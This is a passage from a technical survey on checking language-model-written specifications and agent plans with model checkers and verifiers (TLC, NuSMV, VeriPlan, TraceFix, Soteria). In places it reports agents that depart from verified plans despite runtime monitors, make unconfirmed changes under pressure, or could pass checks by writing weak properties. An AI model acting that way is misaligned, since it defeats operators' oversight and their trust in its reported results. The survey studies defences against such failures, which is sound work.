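The easiest way to test a specification is to plant a bug in it and see whether the checker reports an error. Removing the freshness check, for example, would have exposed the flaw in ChatGPT's one-step model of DynamoDB's Enactors. In the database example, if a reviewer removes the condition `copied` from the `Delete` step, TLC reports a deletion before the copy, so `NoLoss` can at least catch that mistake. A reviewer who then tried to plant a late order would find that the model has no orders to delay. A team can keep a list of bugs to plant from its own past incidents, such as an old plan overwriting a newer one. The list shouldn't come from the language model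 that wrote the specification, because it would probably leave the same things out of both. *Specula* cites earlier tests in which agents' models reproduced known bugs in five real systems.

A reviewer can also check that the TLA+ model reaches the states that matter by giving TLC an invariant that should fail, such as "the old database is never deleted". If TLC reports no violation, the model never reaches the deletion, and every other pass is suspect. This check would have exposed the nine passes in TLA+-Bench whose models never left their initial state.

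A third defence is to translate the same text several times and compare the results. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes an AWS service that does this for written policies, such as an airline's refund rules. Language models first turn the policy into logical rules. When a chatbot answers a customer's question, three language models separately translate the answer into logic, using the variables from those rules. A solver similar to those behind the Alloy Analyzer then tests whether the translations agree and whether the answer follows from the rules.

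They tested it on 563 answers, three times each, with rules that no person had reviewed:

| Agreement required | Faulty answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, a single translation | 27 | 317 (28.0%) | 98.4% |
| Two of three | 14 | 191 (16.9%) | 99.2% |
| All three | 10 | 169 (14.9%) | 99.4% |

Soundness here means the share of all decisions that aren't wrong approvals, so a service that rejected everything would score 100%. A person relying on an approval would care more that 10 of the 179 approvals under the strictest rule, or 5.6%, were wrong. Requiring agreement removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals, but it also nearly halved the number of correct ones. Operators would soon turn off a gate that stopped 85% of good infrastructure plans. An and colleagues reply that a rejection comes with an explanation, which a language model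 can use to revise its answer. On real policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%, as judged by the service itself.

Agreement between translations can't reveal a misreading that all the translators share, like the one about "colleagues" that GPT-5 and many students made in Alloy. Comparing two TLA+ models is also harder than comparing two formulas, because the models may use different variables and steps. A team with a shared model of cloud operations could avoid some of this difficulty by making every translation use the same vocabulary. It could also take a counterexample from one translation and check whether the others allow it.

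Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, have one language model translate a rule into logic, translate the logic back into English, and translate that English into logic again. A formal tool then compares the two formulas. They tested this on Texas traffic and wildlife law with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Rules that failed the comparison had drifted from the original wording 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as rules that passed, so the test is somewhat informative. It can miss errors, though, because an accurate English description of a wrong formula translates back into the same wrong formula. The English version is still worth showing to the operator, who may notice that it never mentions orders.

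*FOL-Proof* (2026) derives the possible readings of a sentence using fixed linguistic rules, without relying on a second language model, and certifies a translation only if it is logically equivalent to one of those readings. If the sentence is ambiguous, the certified reading may not be the one its writer intended.

Logs from the real system give evidence that doesn't depend on how anyone reads the English. SysMoBench cuts each log into small pieces, each containing the state before an action, the action and the state after it. TLC then tests whether the model allows each piece. SIGOPS explains that this gives each action a separate score, so an engineer can see that, say, voting is wrong while everything else fits. The method can't test actions that never occurred. In one run, a way of upgrading a lock had no score because the program hadn't used it. A new plan has no logs, so this method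 can test a team's model of how deletions and upgrades behave, but not the order of steps in the plan.

People can also review the rules and properties themselves. In a case study on Ryanair's refund policy, An and colleagues compared the automatic translation with a manually corrected version. On 62 test questions, wrong approvals fell from two to none, and correct approvals rose from 11 to 20 out of 44. The review took several hours. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because the reviewers ran some of the tests while making corrections and held back only about a third.

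Most of the corrections concerned points that were unclear in the document or covered elsewhere in it. For example, one sentence denies a refund to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but a later passage makes an exception for passengers who were denied boarding. The automatic translation turned both into strict rules that contradict each other. An infrastructure team could easily have the same problem if it had a rule to delete servers with no traffic for a month and explained on a separate page that the standby database never has any.

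Reviewers can check a specification without reading formulas. The AWS service displays each rule as an "if … then" sentence built from fixed templates, so a language model can't introduce a new mistake in the explanation. The service also generates test cases from the rules and shows the consequences. For a plan, the reviewer would check a short list of the properties, the events the model includes, and the assumptions about what other people and programs won't do. The reviewer should see that list again whenever an agent changes the specification after a failed check, because Claude's tendency to assume that races won't happen would show up there as a new assumption.

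## J.P. Morgan and VeriPlan: translating written plans into checkable models

An operator can also skip the specification and ask a language model whether a plan will work. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues at J.P. Morgan compared this approach with a formal one, in which the same language model translated written plans into models for NuSMV, and NuSMV gave the verdict. The language model's direct verdicts were more accurate and took about a third of the time.

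### From written steps to a NuSMV model

The language model receives an English description of the possible actions, the starting situation, the goal and the plan, along with one worked example of a translation. It then writes:

- a true-or-false variable for each fact
- the starting value of each variable
- a rule for each action, which changes the variables only if the action's preconditions hold
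- a counter, called the stage, that puts the actions in order

It writes the goal as the LTL formula F(goal), where F is another way of writing ◇, "eventually".

Suppose an agent proposes to move a shop's database in four steps: stop the old database taking orders, copy it to a new server, switch the shop to the copy, and delete the old database. In NuSMV's language, the plan could look like this:

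```
MODULE main
VAR
  stage    : 0..4;
  writable : boolean;  -- the old database takes orders
  complete : boolean;  -- the new database has every order
  switched : boolean;  -- the shop uses the new database
  deleted  : boolean;  -- the old database is gone
ASSIGN
  init(stage)    := 0;
  init(writable) := TRUE;
  init(complete) := FALSE;
  init(switched) := FALSE;
  init(deleted)  := FALSE;
  next(stage)    := stage < 4 ? stage + 1 : 4;
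  next(writable) := stage = 0 ? FALSE : writable;
  next(complete) := (stage = 1 & !writable) ? TRUE : complete;
  next(switched) := (stage = 2 & complete) ? TRUE : switched;
  next(deleted)  := (stage = 3 & switched) ? TRUE : deleted;
LTLSPEC F (complete & switched & deleted)
```

The notation `a ? b : c` means "if a, then b, otherwise c", and `!` means "not". The model has five reachable states, one before the plan starts and one after each step. All three parts of the goal are true in the last state, so the plan passes. If the database copy came before the step that stops the orders, the condition `!writable` would block the copy, `complete` would stay false, and the switch and the deletion would do nothing. NuSMV would print that run as a counterexample.

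Ramani and colleagues describe NuSMV's bounded mode, which uses a SAT solver, as the Alloy Analyzer does, to check whether any run of at most k steps breaks the property. The bound has to cover the whole plan, because a run shows that the plan misses its goal only if it reaches the end and stays there without having met the goal.

F(goal) is also weaker than an operator would want. It holds if the goal is true at any moment, so the plan would still pass with a fifth step that deletes the new database. FG(goal) fixes this by requiring the goal to become true and stay true. Another problem is that, in a model like this one, a step whose precondition fails has no effect and the counter moves on. If the goal doesn't depend on that step, the plan passes, although a real agent would get an error there and might start improvising. A careful translation would add the property that each step's precondition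 holds when the step is reached.

### Direct judgment did better

The plans came from *PlanBench*, a benchmark by Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) whose tasks involve stacking blocks or delivering packages by truck and plane. Some of its plans reach the goal, some run but miss it, and some contain a step that is impossible at that point in the plan. The original test also requires identifying what is wrong with a bad plan, but Ramani and colleagues asked only whether each plan was valid. They recorded a result as unknown, and left it out of the accuracy figures, if errors in the translation stopped NuSMV from reading it. The fourth column below counts the unknowns as errors.

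| Language model and method | Unknown | Accuracy without unknowns | Accuracy with unknowns as errors | Approved plans that were valid | Valid plans approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with NuSMV | 34.61% | 52.06% | 34% | 59.19% | 45.54% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0% | 80.37% | 80% | 97.00% | 67.99% |
| GPT-5 with NuSMV | 6.87% | 95.89% | 89% | 99.44% | 93.34% |
| GPT-5 alone | 0% | 99.59% | 99.6% | 99.65% | 99.65% |

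(The last two columns leave out the unknowns.)

GPT-5 with NuSMV wrongly approved about 0.3% of all the plans, compared with 0.2% when GPT-5 judged alone. Most of the difference in accuracy came from models that NuSMV couldn't read and from good plans that were rejected. Those mistakes delay an operator but don't destroy a database. The unreadable models are probably the easiest part to fix. Each language model had only one attempt, and GPT-5 ran at its "low" reasoning setting. Error messages helped GPT-4o a great deal when Jouini let it retry its Terraform files.

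The wrong approvals may be harder to remove. Ramani and colleagues found that some of the models GPT-5 generated passed even though they didn't fully reflect the plan. They don't say how many, and they leave classifying these errors to later work. Some of these errors don't lower accuracy, because an unfaithful model of a good plan can still produce the correct verdict. The 95.89% figure is therefore the share of correct verdicts, and the share of faithful models could be lower.

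Language models have quickly become better at judging plans directly. In 2023, GPT-4 gave a correct verdict and explanation for 58.6% of the block-stacking plans in *PlanBench*. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) tested a version of the task with disguised names, and the language model accepted only 3 of 100 correct plans. These tests differ too much for an exact comparison with GPT-5's 99.59%, but the view that language models are hopeless at judging plans is out of date.

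### A straight-line plan has only one path

The plans in this test are fixed lists of actions, and every action has exactly one outcome. Each plan therefore has only one possible run, and a program can check it by simulating its steps. The standard tool for this is VAL, which has existed since 2004. According to *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024), VAL tests whether each action's preconditions hold, applies the action, and compares the final state with the goal. Researchers still use it to grade language models' plans, as in *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), where the plans run to about 40 actions.

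Theorists call this special case path checking. Kuhtz and Finkbeiner (2012) explain in *Efficient Parallel Path Checking for Linear-Time Temporal Logic With Past and Bounds* that the usual algorithms simply step through the path. This is easy even for a complicated LTL formula. A model checker's strength is searching many runs, but here there is only one. The language model's translation can introduce errors, and the search adds almost no benefit to offset that risk.

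Real infrastructure plans branch because steps fail. In the database example, one changed line lets the copy fail:

```
  next(complete) := (stage = 1 & !writable) ? {TRUE, FALSE} : complete;
```

With the braces, NuSMV checks both outcomes. It now finds a run that simulating only the successful case would miss. In this run, the orders stop, the copy fails, and the conditions on the later steps block the switch and the deletion. No data is lost, but the shop can't take orders, because the old database no longer accepts them and the shop never moved to the new one.

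This plan has only four steps, so a language model might well find the problem without help. With 20 steps that can each succeed or fail, there are over a million combinations, and a judge that reasons in prose has to guess which ones matter. Crashes, changes made by other people and agents working at the same time add many more.

Once a plan can branch, "the plan works" can mean several things. Pistore and Vardi (2011), in *The Planning Spectrum*, distinguish three for a plan that has to reach a goal:

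| Kind of plan | What it guarantees | The database plan |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least one run reaches the goal | Works if the copy succeeds |
| Strong | Every run reaches the goal | Impossible if the copy can always fail |
| Strong cyclic | From any point in any run, the goal can still be reached | Repeats the copy until it succeeds |

A strong cyclic plan can run forever only if the copy fails every time, and a fairness assumption rules that out. During a sale, an operator may want a stronger guarantee, such as a rule that the old database takes orders again after three failed copies.

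Ramani and colleagues' results therefore provide little evidence about whether model checking would beat direct judgment on branching plans. The argument that it would is strong, but testing it requires an experiment in which the same language model judges such plans with and without a checker. For a short list of steps that can't fail, their results favour asking GPT-5 directly.

### The case for a model anyway

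Ramani and colleagues still argue for formal verification. They want language models to handle language and deterministic tools to do the reasoning, because a language model's own verdict on a plan comes with no formal guarantee. They also say their framework makes plans more transparent and could remove the need for experts to write the formal models.

The NuSMV file lists the facts, conditions and goal, so a reviewer can see that the copy step in the database plan has no failure outcome and add one. A team can also keep the file and rerun it when the plan changes. If GPT-5 alone approves the plan, the operator gets only a verdict and perhaps a persuasive explanation. But the file is only useful if somebody reads it, because at the error rates J.P. Morgan reported, an unread file is less useful than a direct answer from GPT-5.

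In another experiment, formal checking beat direct judgment by an average of 16.6%. In *FormalJudge*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer small factual questions about an agent's finished run, then used a solver to combine the answers. One of their examples is a trip with an $800 budget and a rule that the hotel must start on the day the flight arrives. The agent spends $750 but books the hotel from March 15, a day before the flight lands on March 16. A language model might overlook the mismatch, but the solver will catch it if both dates are right.

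That experiment checked actions after they had happened, so it isn't direct evidence about plans. The correct answers also came from a vote among three language models, one of which, Claude Opus 4.5, served as the judge in the main comparison. The more useful idea for infrastructure is to extract facts already in structured form, such as prices, with ordinary code and use the language model only for the rest. A team could generate much of a checkable model from the plan data that Terraform exports and avoid many translation errors.

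People can also write the rules for the actions in advance, as Kivi's developers did for Kubernetes. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and Gimenez-Abalos (2026) tested agents against hidden formal models that determine whether each action is possible and whether the goal is reached. The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks offline but only 40% online, where the agents mostly acted without inspecting the state. Agents still produce many bad plans that a check could catch, even though a language model may be excellent at judging simple plans.

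### VeriPlan: letting users confirm the rules

Unlike Ramani and colleagues' method, *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) is built around having a person check the translation. The system helps people with everyday plans, such as cooking a dinner or organising a week.

The user describes the task in English, and GPT-4 writes a plan, picks out the user's rules and sorts them into six categories: fixed times, order, concurrent events, conditions, exclusions and rules for the whole plan. Each category has LTL templates, which GPT-4 fills in and converts into the input language of PRISM, a model checker designed for systems with probabilities. GPT-4 then translates each rule back into English, and the user ticks the correct ones or asks for a new translation. PRISM checks the plan against the ticked rules. GPT-4 gets up to three attempts and receives a list of the broken rules after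 each failure.

The templates show how a mistake could survive the user's review. One translates "the meatballs cannot be cooked until the ingredients … are properly mixed" as

G(¬brownMeatballs U mixingMeatballIngredients)

where U means "until". The leading G makes the rule apply at every moment, including after the mixing has finished. If the second variable is true only during the mixing, the formula allows the cook to brown the meatballs only while mixing them. Without the G, it would say what the user meant. The same template applied to a database would reject a plan that deletes the old copy after copying it, and accept one that deletes it during the copying. The template for a dinner party on Wednesday at six has the opposite fault, since a party on Saturday would satisfy it. An operator who saw only the English sentences would probably tick both.

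Users can also set each rule's strictness with a slider. At 100%, any violation makes the plan invalid. A plan that breaks a softer rule may still pass with a warning. VeriPlan picks the rules for each check at random, favoring stricter ones, so it may skip a softer rule. That may be fine for a preference about morning meetings, but an infrastructure team should keep every rule about deletion at 100%.

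One of the paper's examples shows why a user might loosen a rule that matters. A counsellor has to escort three family members to another room one at a time, as hospital safety rules require, without leaving certain pairs alone together. This is the puzzle of the wolf, the goat and the cabbage, and it can be solved in seven trips by bringing one person back partway through. GPT-4's first few plans fail, and the user lowers one rule to 50%, hoping to escort two people at once. VeriPlan checks only GPT-4's plan, so a failure doesn't show that the rules are impossible to satisfy. A model of all the allowed moves could show whether they are. The engineer would ask the checker to prove that the goal is never reached, and any counterexample would be a working plan.

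Lee and colleagues tested VeriPlan on 12 people recruited through university mailing lists. Each person worked through two of three scenarios and tried four versions of the system in random order: the full one, one without the sliders, one without the rule translator, and GPT-4 alone. They rated each version on seven-point scales. The table gives the p-values for the full system's advantage, where a value below 0.05 counts as significant:

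| Full system compared with | Quality of the output | Usefulness | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.0013 | 0.0257 | 0.0101 |
| No rule translator | 0.0011 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| No sliders | Not significant | 0.047 | Not significant |

Ease of use didn't improve significantly in any comparison. All the scores, including those in the "quality" column, are user ratings, and Lee and colleagues don't report how many of the final plans were correct. People may like a system that checks its work even if the checks are unsound.

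Without the rule translator, five of the 12 participants gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misunderstood their rules and they couldn't correct it. One said that every solution would need double-checking anyway. This suggests that people notice wrong rules when they know the task well, as an operator should. In the interviews, ten participants wanted the checker to suggest how to fix a broken rule or plan, which would also help operators.

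### Nobody has shown this on long plans

The tasks in both experiments were small. Dantas and colleagues surveyed 38 studies and found none that showed model checking at the scale of realistic long tasks, such as software work that can take hundreds of actions. The verified systems they reviewed handle 5 to 30 actions.

They attribute this to state explosion and argue that an agent can choose among about 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) at every step. That fairly describes an agent that decides what to do as it goes along. A plan that is already written is much easier to check, because a straight-line plan of 500 steps has only 501 states. The number of states grows when several agents work at once. Five agents with 100 steps each can be in about 10.5 billion combinations of positions.

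Translation may be the tighter limit for a single agent's plan. If a language model had an independent 1% chance of misrepresenting each step, it would translate a 200-step plan without a mistake only 13% of the time. Ramani and colleagues don't report accuracy by plan length, so the real figure is unknown.

Dantas and colleagues suggest checking only the dangerous parts of a long plan, such as logins, payments and chains of deletions, and treating the rest as harmless. This would shorten both the model and the translation, but somebody has to decide which steps are dangerous. A filter for risky types of action could easily have left out the step of replacing the state file, which led to the loss of Grigorev's course platform.

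## TraceFix: repairing agents' coordination plans from counterexamples

When several agents work at once, they need a plan for the work itself and a coordination plan that sets out who may use each shared resource, who sends messages to whom, and in what order. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Rutgers University in which a language model writes a coordination plan, TLC checks it, and the language model repairs it until TLC finds no more errors. The agents then carry out the plan under a runtime monitor.

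### Three ways for a team to get stuck

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | No agent can take a step | Two agents each hold a lock that the other needs |
| Livelock | Agents keep acting, but nothing gets done | Both agents release their locks, retry at the same moment and collide again |
| Starvation | The team makes progress, but one agent never does | A release manager never gets the build server because developers keep taking it first |

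Lamport, in *Liveness*, writes the absence of these failures as two liveness properties. In words and LTL, they are:

□(some agent is waiting → ◇ some agent gets the resource)

□(agent i is waiting → ◇ agent i gets the resource), for every agent i

The first rules out deadlock and livelock, and the second also rules out starvation.

Agents do get stuck in these ways without a coordination plan. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on a classic puzzle in which five philosophers share five forks and each needs two to eat. When all five acted at once, GPT-5.2 got stuck in 25% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%, compared with 13% for agents that chose at random. Taking turns removed the problem for Gemini, but Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of runs, largely because its agents kept choosing to wait. That is closer to livelock than deadlock, since they could have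 acted.

Gemini's failures fell to zero in 20 runs when the prompt told neighbouring philosophers to reach for opposite forks first. This rule prevents the deadlock in which every philosopher holds one fork and waits for the other.

### From a task description to a checked plan

TraceFix starts from a description of the task in English, which names the participants and resources but doesn't say how to coordinate them. It then works in five stages:

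1. A language model writes a structured list of the agents, the locks and the message channels. Each channel has a sender, a receiver and a set of allowed message labels. An ordinary program rejects lists with basic mistakes, such as a channel to an agent that doesn't exist.
2. The language model writes a PlusCal process for each agent, made up of steps that send or receive messages and take or release locks.
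3. TLC explores every order in which the agents could take these steps.
4. If TLC finds an error, the language model receives the counterexample and edits the processes. The list stays fixed.
5. Once the plan passes, each agent receives its own process as part of its instructions. A monitor rejects any coordination operation that the list doesn't allow.

Agents also make choices, such as whether to approve a change or ask for revisions. PlusCal expresses these with `either` and `or`, and TLC explores both branches even if an agent would almost always take the same one.

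### A developer, a build runner and two locks

In one of the hard tasks, seven agents develop features and take them through review, automated builds and staging. One lock protects the code repository and another protects the build server. Reduced to two agents, the faulty part of the first plan looks like this in PlusCal, with the header and variable declarations left out:

```
fair process (Developer = "dev") {
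  d1: await repo = "free";   repo := "dev";
  d2: await build = "free";  build := "dev";
  d3: repo := "free";  build := "free";
}
fair process (Runner = "ci") {
  r1: await build = "free";  build := "ci";
  r2: await repo = "free";   repo := "ci";
  r3: repo := "free";  build := "free";
}
```

Each label marks one step, and `await` blocks the step until its condition holds. This small model has 13 reachable states, and one of them is a deadlock:

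| What happens | Repository | Build server |
|---|---|---|
| (initial state) | free | free |
| The developer takes the repository | developer | free |
| The runner takes the build server | developer | runner |
| Neither can continue | developer | runner |

The language model repaired the plan so that the developer takes only the repository lock and the runner takes only the build server lock. No agent waits for a second lock, so a circular wait can't form.

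Another possible repair would make both agents take the repository lock first. The choice would matter if the runner needed that lock to stop anyone from changing the code during a build, because TraceFix's repair would remove that protection and TLC would still pass the plan.

The same plan had a second error. The reviewer stopped after three approvals, but a developer whose build failed later could request another review and never get an answer. The repaired reviewer keeps working until every developer has reported being done.

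TLC found a similar error 97 steps into another task, in which seven agents write a survey paper. The data analyst finished after handling each researcher's first request, so when one researcher had to revise a section and asked for new figures, that researcher, the reviewer and the editor were left waiting. After two repairs, TLC explored 7.7 million states without finding an error.

### Results on 48 tasks

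Xia and colleagues wrote 16 families of tasks, each in three levels of difficulty. They include software builds, database changes, laboratory work and CI/CD, the automated building and release of software. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and repaired the plans, and all 48 eventually passed:

| Difficulty | Passed at the first attempt | Needed repair | Total repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 of 16 | 2 | 2 |
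| Medium | 12 of 16 | 4 | 6 |
| Hard | 4 of 16 | 12 | 21 |
| All | 30 of 48 (62.5%) | 18 | 29 |

No plan needed more than four repairs. Deadlocks caused 20 of the 29 repairs, and most of the rest came from syntax errors or checks that timed out.

Claude Opus 4.5 passed only 16% of the tasks in TLA+-Bench, but TraceFix leaves less for the language model to write. It supplies the outline of the PlusCal program, the operations for locks and messages, and the properties to check. Because the properties are fixed, the model can't pass by writing weak ones.

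All nine tasks involving only locks passed on the first attempt, including one with seven dining philosophers. Claude used the well-known method of taking locks in a fixed order. A single language model planning for the whole team can apply this rule to every agent, whereas Hasan and BusiReddyGari's agents each had to guess what the others would do.

Repair from TLC's output has worked in other systems too. *ModelWisdom* (2026) describes a tool that repeats the cycle until the model has no errors or the tool reaches a limit on attempts. In *Specula*, one round fixed 91.3% of the errors in models and invariants, and none took more than four rounds. But *TLA-Prover* (2026) reports no benefit from three rounds of TLC's feedback, because its specially trained language model kept repeating the same mistake. The method seems to need a language model that can interpret the counterexample.

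A counterexample also doesn't show whether the model or the property is wrong. In the *Specula* case that took four rounds, the invariant required that the two gateways of a network link never both be on standby, but TLC kept finding legitimate situations in which they were. TraceFix mostly avoids this problem because its properties are so general that a violation nearly always means the plan is faulty.

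### What TLC checked

| Property | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | Two agents hold the same lock |
| Freedom from deadlock | Work remains, but no agent can take a step |
| No orphan locks | The agents finish, but one still holds a lock |
| Drained channels | The agents finish, but a message remains unread |

These results hold for a fixed number of agents and, by default, at most three waiting messages per channel. A plan that could exceed the message limit fails the check, so the limit doesn't leave any of a passing plan's behaviour unchecked.

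Every final check took less than 60 seconds, and half took less than one second. Five repairs simplified plans whose earlier checks had run out of time, either by lowering the message limit or by modeling retries of failed work more simply. The agents still retried in the original way when they ran the plan, so the model no longer covered everything they might do.

Xia and colleagues later rechecked five of the hard tasks with limits of three, five and seven messages. Four passed at every limit. The fifth, a manufacturing task, timed out after 300 seconds even at the default limit, so its earlier pass in under a minute presumably came from a smaller model.

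None of the four properties covers whether the agents do the right work. In one family, a database migration must finish before the team deploys the software that depends on it, but a plan that deployed the software first could still satisfy all four properties. A team using TraceFix for infrastructure would have to add an invariant for this order.

The deadlock check also misses cases where only some agents are stuck. If the developer and the runner block each other while a third agent keeps checking whether the release is finished, TLC reports no deadlock because the third agent can always take another step. Detecting this failure requires a liveness property, and TraceFix checks none.

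### What checking termination would require

The property itself is short:

◇(every agent has finished)

TraceFix already declares its processes weakly fair, but an agent that competes for a busy lock would need strong fairness.

Choices need a further assumption. A reviewer who keeps asking for revisions is still taking steps, so fairness for the reviewer's process doesn't guarantee an approval. PlusCal has no direct way to require that a process eventually takes a particular branch. In the mailing-list thread *toy strong fairness PlusCal example* (2025), Stephan Merz solves this by adding a formula to the TLA+ translation. For the reviewer, it could be:

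`SF_vars(review /\ approved')`

This requires that, if the reviewer keeps getting chances to approve, the reviewer eventually does. Lamport's *The Alternating Bit Protocol* avoids the same limit by splitting a process in two, so that each branch can have its own fairness condition.

Xia and colleagues say they don't check liveness because a reviewer can reject bad work forever, and requiring termination would fail plans that correctly allow this. A team could instead check that the release finishes if the reviewer eventually approves each feature. This would expose livelocks and starvation caused by the plan itself.

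For infrastructure, limiting retries is probably better, for example by calling a person after three rejections. The model would need a counter for rejections, which adds states, but the plan would no longer depend on the reviewer eventually approving.

### What happened when agents ran the plans

Xia and colleagues compared four ways of running the agents in simulated environments:

- Monitored agents received the verified plan, and the monitor rejected undeclared operations.
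- Mediated agents left all lock and message operations to a program that followed the plan.
- Prompt-only agents received instructions based on the plan and the same tools, but the monitor checked only that each tool existed.
- Chat-only agents shared a chat room, with no plan, locks or channels.

Each setup ran all 48 tasks with two language models, GPT-5 mini and the weaker GPT-5 nano. The researchers injected no faults, one fault or two, such as a failed build, and repeated every combination three times. That makes 48 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 3,456 runs. These are the results for GPT-5 mini:

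| Setup | Average share of objectives met | Runs that met every objective | Runs with deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Prompt-only | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Mediated | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Chat-only | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The monitor rejected 1,354 operations, about three per run. Mediated agents got stuck least often but finished fewer tasks, because the mediator couldn't adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly.

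With GPT-5 nano, average completion fell by about 15 percentage points for the monitored and mediated teams, and by 30 to 36 for the other two. Xia and colleagues say the verified plan prevented much of the loss, but the prompt-only agents had instructions from the same plan, so enforcement is the more likely explanation.

In a separate ablation that changed only the plan and kept the rest of the system the same, Xia and colleagues compared plans that passed TLC with plans that failed. They took 15 tasks with a passing and a failing version of the plan and ran each version nine times under the monitor, for 270 runs. Deadlock or livelock fell from 31.1% of runs with the failing plans to 14.1% with the passing ones, and average completion rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. The difference was largest when they injected faults, which makes sense because many of the errors appear only when an agent has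 to repeat work.

This is the best evidence that the repairs help, though the sample is small. The percentages correspond to 42 and 19 stuck runs out of 135, and as few as five bad plans could account for all 42. The benefit was also less consistent for tasks whose checks had originally run out of time.

The developer and runner task was one of the 15. With two injected faults, the repaired plan met every objective and the faulty one met 70.8%. No run of either plan ended in deadlock or livelock, so the circular wait that TLC found never appeared in 18 runs, and the faulty plan apparently missed objectives for another reason.

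### Why verified teams still got stuck

TLC checks a plan on the assumption that every agent follows its process step by step, but the monitor checks only whether an operation is on the list. Suppose the list allows the developer to use both locks. The repair changes the developer's process but not the list, so an agent that ignores its instructions can still take the repository and then ask for the build server. The monitor permits both requests, so the deadlock can recur.

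Xia and colleagues attribute the stuck runs in the monitored setup to such departures from the verified order, but these may not explain all of them. Their figure for stuck runs includes both deadlock and livelock, TLC didn't check for livelock, and some models left out part of the retry behaviour. The mediated teams also got stuck in 4.5% of runs, even though the mediator made it impossible to violate the plan.

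To fix this, Xia and colleagues propose giving the monitor a program counter for each agent, which records where the agent is in its verified process. After the developer locks the repository, the counter would show that the next lock operation is to release it, so the monitor would reject a request for the build server. They call this the most immediate next step but haven't tested it.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) tested a similar idea by showing a single customer-service agent only the tools allowed at its current stage. Simulated customers pressed the agent to skip a required confirmation. An ordinary GPT-4.1 agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 of 50 tasks, while the restricted agent made none and completed about as many tasks. This suggests that enforcing the order of steps need not make an agent much less useful, but the experiment didn't include several agents competing for locks.

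A program counter would also have to allow for tool failures, or it could make agents as inflexible as the mediated ones. It can only block wrong steps, not make an agent take the right one. If the developer takes the repository lock and then does nothing, the other agents still wait. An operator would need a timeout that releases the lock or calls a person, and the model should include that timeout as a step.

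*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) avoids the repair cycle. A person or a language model writes one workflow for the whole team, and a program derives each agent's part from it. One agent owns each loop and tells the others whether another round will follow, so a reviewer can't leave while a developer still needs a review. A Lean proof shows that the derived programs never deadlock. The workflow language has messages but no locks, so the proof doesn't cover agents that compete for a build server outside the workflow.

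Some teams can avoid the problem by using one agent, which has no teammates to wait for. TraceFix took about ten minutes and $4.33 on average to produce a verified plan, and each run then took 93 seconds and cost $0.19. A single agent doing the tasks in sequence took about 304 seconds and cost $0.10, though Xia and colleagues don't report how much of the work it completed. The team of agents makes up for the planning time after three runs. For a migration that happens once, the single agent would finish sooner and cost less.

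## Soteria: proving a plan before the first tool call

Even a single agent can skip a step or take steps in the wrong order. Soteria, a system from Princeton University and the data company Snowflake, makes the agent write its whole plan before it calls any tool. It then uses Dafny, an automated program verifier, to try to prove that the plan obeys a set of formal rules on every path (He, Desai and colleagues, *SOTERIA*, 2026). While the agent works, a monitor checks each call against the same rules.

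### Tool contracts and policy formulas

A language model drafts a specification from the written policy and the tool descriptions. People then check the draft against the policy clause by clause, and the agent can reuse the checked specification for every task in that domain.

The specification includes tool contracts, which describe individual calls. A contract's precondition states what must be true of the inputs, and its postcondition states what the tool guarantees about the result. A payment tool, for example, may require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee a confirmation ID.

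The rest consists of policy formulas, which cover the order of calls and the data that passes between them. One airline rule allows an agent to cancel a reservation only after confirming that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it:

∀c : Cancel. ∃f : No-Flown. f ≺ c ∧ f.reservation = c.reservation ∧ f.result = true

∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is" and ≺ means "happens before". So before every cancellation, a No-Flown call on the same reservation must have returned true. A formula can also require a value to come from a particular source. For instance, a refund amount must come from an earlier lookup of the reservation, so the agent can't invent one. An infrastructure team could apply the same kind of rule to the ID of any server that an agent deletes.

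The agent writes its plan as a branching state machine. Each step makes at most one tool call and then moves to another state, and conditions called guards determine which branch the plan follows. The plan ends in an accepting state if the task is done, or in a halting state if the plan can't safely continue.

### A faulty cancellation plan

In the paper's main example, an agent writes this plan to cancel a reservation:

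| State | What the agent does | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | Looks up the reservation | CHECK_AGE |
| CHECK_AGE | Works out the hours since booking | CHECK_RULES |
| CHECK_RULES | Makes no call | DO_CANCEL if 24 hours or less, otherwise NOT_PERMITTED |
| DO_CANCEL | Cancels the reservation | DONE |

Dafny starts with the preconditions. It carries forward everything it knows about the plan's variables, including what the earlier tools guarantee and which guards were true. For each call it has to prove

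Σ ∧ g ⇒ P

where Σ is what it knows in that state, g is the guard and P is the tool's precondition. Suppose the cancellation tool requires a valid reservation ID. The plan passes, because it can start only with a valid one.

Next, Dafny checks that no state is a dead end, meaning that at least one guard is true whatever the earlier calls returned. The guards "at most 24 hours" and "more than 24 hours" cover every number, so the plan passes this check. Dafny also rejects any plan that has an unreachable state. Intel's engineers had to look for unreachable parts of a model themselves, by reading TLC's counts.

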